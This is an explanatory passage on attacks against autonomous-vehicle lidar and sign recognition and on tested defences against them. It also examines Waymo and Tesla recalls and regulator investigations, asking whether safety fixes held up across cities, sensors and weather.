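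The researchers could arrange false points in a chosen pattern, such as the shape of a car, on only one of the seven lidars, the VLP-16. Earlier studies of false objects had all assumed that an attacker could do this. On the VLP-32c, false points appeared in pairs at the same distance, and on the newer lidars the attacker could not control the pattern. Conclusions from the VLP-16 therefore overstated the danger of realistic false objects on other sensors.

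The same conclusions also made some defences look safer than they were. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) assumed that an attacker could add at most 200 points, the most achieved in its own tests on a VLP-16. Its software defences relied on attackers being unable to imitate a complete car. With better equipment, Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000 points on the same sensor model, so the assumption no longer held even for that sensor.

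### One protection, five sets of training data

How well a lidar protection works also depends on the software that processes the scans. Sato and colleagues placed a false car in recorded scans and scattered its points as the random timing of each of five lidars would. They then tested five versions of one detector design, PointPillars, each trained on different data. The table shows the share of attempts in which each version reported the false car, averaged over the five lidars.

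| Training data | Without randomisation | With randomisation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open | 100% | 16% | 84 points |
| Apollo (Baidu's driving software) | 88% | 10% | 78 points |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Timing randomisation protected a detector trained on Waymo Open very well but did not protect the same design trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes and Lyft versions could recognise a car from as few as ten lidar points, so the scattered points of a false car could still trigger them. The same sensitivity made real cars harder for an attacker to hide. Retraining a detector for a new city could therefore strengthen or weaken its protection even if the lidar stays the same.

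Fingerprinting worked better against attacks that hide real objects than against attacks that add false ones. At the strength found on the XT32, it cut the success of false-car attacks by only 3% on average. Compared with the VLP-16, attacks that hide a real car succeeded 63% less often on the XT32 and 35% less often on the Helios, which uses timing randomisation.

These detection gains did not predict how well a car would drive. In a simulator, Baidu's Apollo software drove at 40 km/h towards another car, and the attack began when the gap had shrunk to 20 metres. The car crashed in all ten runs with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, despite the Helios's 35% reduction. It never crashed with the XT32, although up to 32% of attacks still fooled the detector. This is probably because the attack hid the other car too rarely to mislead the software that tracks objects from one scan to the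 next.

### Tests at 60 km/h

In a 2025 security conference paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested three production lidars that use fingerprinting. The Livox Mid-360's protection was too simple to stop even the earlier attack. On the XT32 and the AT128, the earlier attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, but a new attack designed to overcome fingerprinting removed 96% on the XT32 and 100% on the AT128. The XT32 had done best in the earlier study, and its protection failed even though the sensor had not changed.

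They also drove a car with a roof lidar past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h and attacked it from as far as 110 metres away. The table gives the attack success rate at 60 km/h and the rate at which the detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack success | Horizon, detection without attack | AT128, attack success | AT128, detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
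| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The Horizon results are clear because the detector found the pedestrian reliably until the attack began. At 20 to 30 metres, the AT128's detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, so the lower success rate there isn't evidence that fingerprinting helped. The AT128 results are most convincing beyond 50 metres. Speed made no clear difference for either lidar.

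In a separate test, driving software controlled a small vehicle, which hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h after the attack hid the car from the vehicle's lidar, a VLP-32c. The VLP-32c has neither random timing nor fingerprinting, so the test can't show whether the XT32 would still prevent crashes under the newer attack. Neither study covers the lidars that robotaxi companies such as Waymo build for themselves, which may have other protections.

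Sato and colleagues recommend that cars check for the random scatter of points that such attacks cause, and slow down when they find it. The check would not depend on one lidar's pulse design, but snow also scatters points, so a threshold tuned in dry weather might slow the car needlessly in snow.

### Newer lidar defences

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) try to recover the real scene from an attacked scan. A lidar normally records the strength of the returning light over time but keeps only the strongest peak. Their network uses the whole recording to separate real echoes from false ones. It also compares the signals from lasers that fire at the same moment, because an attack looks similar in all of them while real echoes differ.

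A network trained only on simulated attacks, added to KITTI and nuScenes scans, recovered at least 82% of the hidden vehicles in simulation. On a real lidar it recovered 92% when the scene was static and 73% while driving. This is good evidence of transfer from simulation to one real sensor, but transfer to other lidars may be harder because the network needs recordings that most lidars discard, and five of the nine models in the 2023 study fire only one laser at a time.

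*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype lidar chip with a stricter fingerprint. The chip randomises both the interval between its two pulses and their relative strength, and accepts an echo only if both match. With a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of measurements survived an attack, compared with none when the check was off.

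Nonaka and colleagues tested the prototype against the 2023 attack, which ordinary fingerprinting on the XT32 already largely withstood, but not against the newer attack that defeats such fingerprinting. The 73% therefore doesn't show how much the second check adds. They tested indoors and applied the check afterwards to recorded data from two scans, so it has not yet run live on the chip.

Other attacks avoid these protections. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies how mirrors can mislead a lidar. A fingerprint check would accept the light a mirror returns because it is the lidar's own. The study proposes countermeasures such as checking with a thermal camera, but does not validate them in a complete driving system. Its experiments used one family of spinning lidars, at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

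An attack can also make a car misjudge its own position, which many systems estimate by matching lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) compares the lidar's estimate with one from motion sensors, which a laser can't affect. Estimates from motion sensors drift over time, so a developer has to decide how large a disagreement counts as an attack, and a limit that suits one route may be wrong for another.

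### Altered signs and commercial cars

Laboratory studies have shown that stickers can make sign-recognition networks miss a stop sign or report a sign that isn't there. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks that hide signs and tested them on four commercially sold cars from 2023 and 2024. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. Their overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

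The two successful attacks both hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three runs. The original papers had reported success rates below 50% for these attacks against unfamiliar models. Laboratory results therefore overestimated the risk for most of the cars and underestimated it for one.

Three of the four cars also remember a sign until they pass it. Wang and colleagues showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

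$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign shown}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The memory can't fully explain the results, because the attacks fooled the car that has it, while the car without it resisted every attack. The cars' unknown recognition models probably matter too.

Sign memory also changes how much a defence helps. The next table applies the formulas to three invented defences that each lower the attack's success rate per moment by 20 percentage points, assuming ten moments per sign.

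| Purpose of the attack | Success per moment, without → with defence | Success against the car, without → with defence | Gain in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign | 90% → 70% | 35% → 3% | 32 points |
| Hide a sign | 50% → 30% | 0.1% → almost 0% | 0.1 points |
| Show a false sign | 50% → 30% | 99.9% → 97.2% | 2.7 points |

The three defences would score the same in a laboratory test of single images, but in the car one is very useful and the other two are nearly worthless. The moments are not really independent, so the actual figures would be less extreme, but a defence validated only in the laboratory could still help much more or much less on the road than it did there.

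Wang and colleagues tested in bright afternoon sun at 5 mph (8 km/h), so their results are weak evidence about night driving or higher speeds. They did not test any car both with and without a defence.

### A guarantee against patches

A new attack can overturn a defence that rests only on test results, as happened with fingerprinting. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer. One such method against stickers, or patches, is derandomised smoothing. For a network that classifies signs, it works as follows:

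1. Show the network one narrow vertical band of the image, blank out the rest and record its answer.
2. Repeat this for every horizontal position of the band. A band that runs off one edge continues at the other.
3. Choose the answer with the most votes.

A patch can affect only the bands that overlap it. If the bands are *b* pixels wide and the patch is *m* pixels wide, it touches at most *m* + *b* − 1 of them. In the worst case, each of those votes moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the answer can't change if

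$$\text{winner's votes} - \text{runner-up's votes} > 2\,(m+b-1)$$

Suppose the image is 100 pixels wide, the bands are 10 pixels wide and the patch is 15 pixels wide. The patch affects at most 24 votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 48 votes to guarantee the result. If "stop" gets 70 votes and "speed limit" gets 15, no single patch of that width can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position. If the votes are 60 and 20, there is no guarantee. Two such patches would raise the required lead to more than 96 of the 100 votes, so the guarantee depends on the assumed number of patches as well as their size.

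The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness, since the bands can agree on the wrong sign. It also doesn't cover glare or dirt across the whole image, or a detector that fails to find the sign.

The proof holds for any camera and any city, but the share of images that qualify for the guarantee may change. In fog, for example, the bands may disagree more often, leaving fewer images with a sufficient lead. The camera's focal length can also matter. A sticker 20 centimetres wide spans more than 15 pixels within about 17 metres of a camera with a focal length of 1,260 pixels, and within about 27 metres of one with 2,060. A network that reads an unscaled part of the image would therefore lose its guarantee farther from the sign with the second camera. If the software scales every sign to the same size, only the share of the sign that the sticker covers matters.

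### Two cameras and four driving conditions

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several defences without such a proof. Their system uses a mid-range and a long-range front camera with different fields of view. It reduces fine detail in the images to erase small alterations, uses a network trained to react less sharply to small changes, and flags images when the network's output is too uncertain. It then takes a vote over successive frames.

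The defence was tested on 500 short driving sequences from three existing datasets and the researchers' own recordings in Texas. Of these, 230 were urban, 120 on highways, 80 at night and 70 in rain. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. The disturbances included natural ones such as raindrops and dirt, so these rates do not measure protection against deliberate attack alone.

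The evaluation separates results by condition and camera, as a test of transfer should, but the headline figure combines them. That figure could hide a complete failure in some conditions, which an attacker could exploit by waiting for them. For example, if every sequence counts equally and the undefended system is equally vulnerable everywhere, a defence that did nothing at night or in rain would give the same overall result if it cut attack success to about 10% in other conditions.

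### How widely researchers have tested defences

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, surveys 237 papers published up to May 2025. It classifies 115 as work on defences, but only 33 of those concern autonomous systems such as cars and robots. The other 82 deal with computer vision in general, where test sets rarely include the changes in camera, distance or light that occur in driving.

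The survey also scores 30 defences on speed, adaptability to new threats, ease of interpretation and use of computing resources. None of these scores measures whether a defence worked on more than one sensor, at several distances or in different light, so a high score is not evidence that the defence transfers across those conditions.

Of the lidar defences described here, only the manufacturers' own features have been tested on several production models. The chip and the reconstruction network have each been tested on one real lidar. Only the two-camera sign defence has published tests both at night and in rain, and those tests used recorded images, so they don't show whether the car would have stopped at the sign.

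## Fixes on cars in service

Regulators' files can show how cars behaved after a developer installed a fix across a whole fleet. In the United States, most of these files come from the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a recall report describing the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update or a new limit on where and when the car drives, so no car has to go back to a workshop. NHTSA can also start a preliminary evaluation, extend it into an engineering analysis, or open a recall query when it doubts that an earlier recall solved the problem.

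An incident after a fix doesn't always mean that the fix failed to transfer. The fix may have been too weak even in the setting where developers tuned it, or the new incident may have a different cause. Demonstrating a failure of transfer would require records showing that the fix reduced incidents more in one city, sensor setup or kind of weather than in another.

Waymo filed three recalls between December 2025 and July 2026 that allow at least a partial check.

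| Recall | Vehicles | Sensor generation | Defect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth | The car stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's signals were still active | Software update, complete on 17 November 2025 |
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth | The car slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop | Weather limits and map changes on 20 April 2026, with a final remedy to follow |
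| 26E035, July 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth | The car drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |

### A school-bus fault that arrived with an update

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that was letting students off, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

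Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have a feature that makes them clear the way for priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on to clear the way. The feature predated the release and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour before. A change to the lidar features seems to have disrupted Yang's fused detector in a similar way.

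The update makes the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way, and it also changes other aspects of how they behave around school buses. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports that the city's schools had counted six incidents since May 2025, three months before the release. Any that happened before late August must have had another cause, which the fix may not have removed.

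### After the update in Austin

The best record of what followed comes from Austin, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November and counted five violations since 5 November, the day Waymo told the district that the software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses pick up and drop off students, and Waymo refused. The letter counted 19 violations in total, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office. The total had reached 24 by the middle of January.

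| Period | Violations reported in Austin |
|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November 2025 | 14 |
| 5 to 20 November, mostly during the staged installation | 5 |
| 20 November to mid-January | 5 |

Some cars involved in the second group of violations may not yet have had the update. That can't explain the third group, because every car had the update by 17 November. Excluding holidays, the third period had about five weeks of school, so violations continued at about one a week, which is not clearly below the rate before the fix. However, the number of Waymo cars in Austin may have grown, and the district did not count how often they met a stopped bus without breaking the law.

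Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in December that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The Austin figures allow a rough check. The district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 970 in five school weeks. Waymo's five violations were about 0.5% of that number. The claim holds in Austin only if Waymo cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, and neither Waymo nor the district has reported that share.

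In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses of different makes and a parking lot, where Waymo tested two of its cars for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said another two or three violations followed. These could be a small failure of transfer from parked buses in a quiet lot to loading buses on a busy street. But Waymo has not said what, if anything, it changed because of the tests, so the data may also have gone into a later release.

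### The wrong answer from a remote agent

One of the January violations resulted from a remote agent's error, which the update could not have fixed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed it.

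The car had stopped and was waiting for an answer, so the planning fault behind the recall did not cause this incident. The update changed what a car does once it has detected that a bus is loading. Here the software could not determine whether the bus was loading and relied on a person, who gave the wrong answer.

The share of encounters that end in this kind of violation is roughly the share in which the software requests help multiplied by the agents' error rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software requests help in 5% of encounters and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. One encounter in 1,000 then ends in a violation, however good the planning is. If buses in a new city look less familiar and the software requests help in 20% of encounters, four in 1,000 do, although neither the software nor the agents have become worse. A backup that works well in one city can therefore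 work less well in the next. The NTSB report does not include the actual rates.

### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, and most of the recorded incidents happened after the fix was complete. Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

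A fix may have helped even if most incidents happened after it. If a fleet has 10 incidents in the 10 school weeks before a fix and 15 in the 25 weeks after it, 60% of the incidents follow the fix, but the weekly rate has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6.

Waymo's reply makes this reading less likely for the first few months. If violations mostly stopped in March, most of the later ones happened between mid-November and March, a period with about as many school weeks as the part of the school year before the fix. More incidents in a similar number of weeks suggest the November update by itself did little, unless the cars were also meeting many more buses.

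The improvement since March is probably real. Before the fix was complete, Waymo received 12 citations in 51 days, or about 1.6 a week. At that rate it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. It received none, which is very unlikely to be luck. But citations are an incomplete measure. By 20 November 2025, the Austin and Atlanta schools had together documented 25 violations, about twice the number of citations that Waymo had linked to the fault. Waymo has not said which of its changes brought the improvement.

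None of this is good evidence about transfer between cities. The violations known to have followed the fix happened in Austin, where the cars had already been passing buses, and on the same generation of sensors, so the simpler explanation is that the fix was inadequate. Separate violation rates for Austin and Atlanta, before and after 17 November, would show whether the fix helped more in one city.

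### Two fixes for freeway construction zones

The construction-zone recall is a clearer case of a fix followed by problems elsewhere. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars entered planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, after failing to recognise the signs at closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

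The fix appears to have worked in Arizona and failed in California, but the cars also entered the closures in different ways. In Phoenix they drove past ramp signs, while in the Bay Area they drove between cones marking a closed lane, either because they did not recognise the construction zone or because they gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. A measure aimed at closed ramps would probably not have stopped cars from driving between cones in Phoenix either. The fix seems to have covered one narrow kind of failure, as Patch Gaussian did in the tests of Mintun and colleagues.

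Waymo restricted freeway driving again and wrote a broader fix. The June update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

The incursions resumed in November, when three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 11 November barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The DMV pointed out that the new incidents occurred after Waymo's corrective actions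 and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

Both the May and the November incidents happened in the Bay Area, so a change of location can't explain why the June fix fell short. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were arguably a new situation, since moving police cars were controlling the traffic instead of cones. The closure near Burlingame was the kind of situation the update was meant to handle.

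Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, not only in California. It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The decision makes sense because the fleet shares most of its software, so a fault found in one city may well be present in the others.

In the school-bus and flood recalls, and in at least some of the construction recall's cases, the car detected what it needed to and then made the wrong decision, as TransFuser++ did at a blocked road in simulation. The perception tests in earlier sections can't measure this kind of error, and a fix that raised mAP would not have prevented these incidents.

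### Weather limits and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and restricted its service on the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars respond to water.

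Such a limit can be applied faster than a software update. Waymo applied this one within a day, whereas the school-bus update took several weeks from diagnosis to full installation. A limit also works with any sensor setup, since a car that isn't on the road doesn't need to recognise water. But its safety depends on the rule for when to apply it. Suppose an operator keeps cars off certain roads when more than 30 millimetres of rain fall in an hour. Where streets flood at 40 millimetres, the rule keeps the cars safe but sometimes stops them unnecessarily. Where drains are worse and streets flood at 20, the cars will still be driving in a flood when between 20 and 30 millimetres fall. Waymo has not published its rule.

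There was reason for doubt within the first month. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May after its cars had difficulty with flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* reports that the original incident happened in San Antonio and that a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta.

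The Atlanta incident comes closest in these files to a failure of transfer, because Waymo introduced the limits after a flood in Texas and they did not keep a car out of the water in Georgia. There are other explanations. The recall dealt with faster roads, so the limits may not have covered the street in Atlanta. If the limits depend on official flood alerts, the alert may also have come too late.

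### San Francisco in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, 58.7 millimetres of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, almost nine tenths of the city's normal November total. Waymo had followed the storm for hours, reduced its fleet and kept in touch with the emergency services, but the mayor said at least five of its cars got stuck on flooded streets. Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 in the morning. One passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at a flooded junction and that staff needed half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane by remote control.

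This failure differed from the one in the recall. In April a car drove on through water, while the San Francisco videos showed cars standing in water and blocking traffic. Stopping is safer for the passenger than driving into a flood at speed, but a car stopped in a junction can hold up emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars had blocked junctions in the city before, during a power cut in December 2025. In November, Waymo timed the operating limit badly. It reduced the fleet in advance but left enough cars on the road for several to get stuck.

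Waymo acted earlier before the next storm. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that it suspended its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November because of forecasts of heavy rain and flooding. A complete pause prevents flood incidents in any city and with any sensors, but it leaves riders without the service.

It is unclear whether Waymo had a final remedy by the time of the November incidents. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report once it could describe one. The November accounts do not mention a completed remedy, and the Los Angeles Times refers only to the tighter weather limits and to software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on. Engadget writes that Waymo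 issued a software update after the April incident, but the May recall report lists only operating limits and map changes. If the final remedy was not yet installed, the November incidents are evidence about the interim limits, not about a fix to the driving software.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it was removing the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y cars and would rely on cameras. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, needs a driver who watches the road and can take over. A camera-only car has no radar to fall back on in fog or glare, so Tesla's software must detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this degradation detection.

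In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of this function to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the upgrade followed nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is examining whether the function detects when glare, dust or other obstructions in the air reduce visibility, and whether it warns drivers properly. This partly concerns transfer between conditions, since a function that detects a dark or blocked camera may not detect glare from a low sun.

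On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on an Electrek article. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". NHTSA reportedly thinks it may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a camera-only system. The document could help establish responsibility, but an opinion inside the company does not measure what radar would have contributed in the nine crashes.

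The agency is also examining a change that Tesla made to the warning in 2024, when it turned the alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. The protection that a driver gets depends on two steps:

$$P(\text{driver takes over}) = P(\text{software detects the problem}) \times P(\text{driver responds to the warning})$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose an update raises detection from 60% to 75% of cases of poor visibility, while a quieter warning lowers the driver's response rate from 80% to 60%. The driver then takes over in 45% of cases instead of 48%. A laboratory test of the detector alone would record a gain of 15 points, although the car would be slightly less safe. NHTSA therefore needs to examine the detector and the warning together.

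The nine crashes can't show whether degradation detection works, because the public reports don't include how often the function warned a driver in glare or fog who then avoided a crash. The crashes also can't show what radar would have changed, since that would require comparing cars with and without radar in similar conditions.

A more recent crash is even harder to interpret. On 13 October 2026, just before midnight, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD switched on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. The cones, flares and emergency lights marking the closure can confuse a camera at night, but if the driver was asleep, a correct visibility warning might have made no difference. Five years earlier, NHTSA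 had begun investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles, and a recall of about two million cars followed. A single crash cannot show how the rate of such crashes has changed, so the Fairfield crash is not evidence that the recall failed.

### New cities and the sixth generation

Waymo's evidence that its system works in many places consists largely of comparisons with human drivers. In December 2025 Peña said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure covers the whole system across all its cities, so it doesn't isolate the gain from any one fix. A Los Angeles Times analysis of NHTSA data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries. This is reassuring about severity, but injury counts would miss most of the incidents described here.

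How Waymo enters new cities is in some ways more informative than its statistics. It launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions two months later. The company evidently does not assume that what its cars learned in Phoenix or Los Angeles carries over to a Colorado winter. Its cars use freeways in only five of 13 areas, which also suggests that it does not assume transfer between areas, although permits and business reasons may explain part of this.

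The sixth-generation Ojai taxis are designed to perform better in adverse conditions, but that is an aim, not a test result. The recall files give a little evidence about them. The flood recall covers both generations, so the new sensors did not remove the fault. This is unsurprising, because the car in the April incident had detected the water but responded to it wrongly. The construction recall covers only the fifth generation, but this does not show that the sixth did better. According to Waymo's report, the vehicles outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a driver.

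Los Angeles offers a better test, because both generations drive there on the same streets and in the same weather and traffic. If Waymo published incidents per mile for each generation before and after a fix, the figures would come close to the controlled sensor comparisons described earlier, provided that the two generations drove similar routes at similar times.

### Control groups and missing records

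A before-and-after count can't separate a fix's effect from the effects of other changes. After November 2025, Waymo made further software changes and ran tests with the Austin buses, and the school calendar affected how often its cars met a bus. A control group of similar cars driving at the same time without the fix would account for most of this.

Staged installation briefly provides a comparison group of cars without the fix, but usually with too few incidents to be useful. Waymo installed the school-bus update over 13 days. At the earlier rate of 12 citations in 51 days, the whole fleet would have received about three in that time without any fix. If half the cars had the update on average and it had no effect, the expected number would be about 1.5 for each half, so a difference between zero and two could easily be due to chance.

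A larger comparison would take months. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations amount to about 0.8 per million miles. To distinguish a halving of this rate from chance, Waymo would need roughly 28 million miles with the fix and another 28 million without it, or about 28 weeks of driving by the whole fleet at its size in autumn 2025. Few companies would leave half their cars with a known fault around school buses for that long, and regulators would be right to object. Simulating recorded encounters with and without the fix avoids this problem, but the doubts about simulators discussed earlier apply here too.

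Reporting is incomplete too. Austin's violations were found because the district has a camera on every bus. A city without cameras could have just as many violations and report almost none, and anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the fix had transferred well to the second. Waymo also wrote the recall reports itself. NHTSA can demand more information, but the public usually sees the manufacturer's explanation of the cause.

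Regulators hold some information that is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that the total number of school-bus incidents is hidden. The majority that followed the fix could therefore be six out of ten, which would be compatible with chance, or 60 out of 100. Tesla has withheld more. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in moving traffic with driver assistance switched on, and that a Dutch file is also sealed. Without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether an existing fix failed or the cars met a problem that Tesla had not yet tried to fix.
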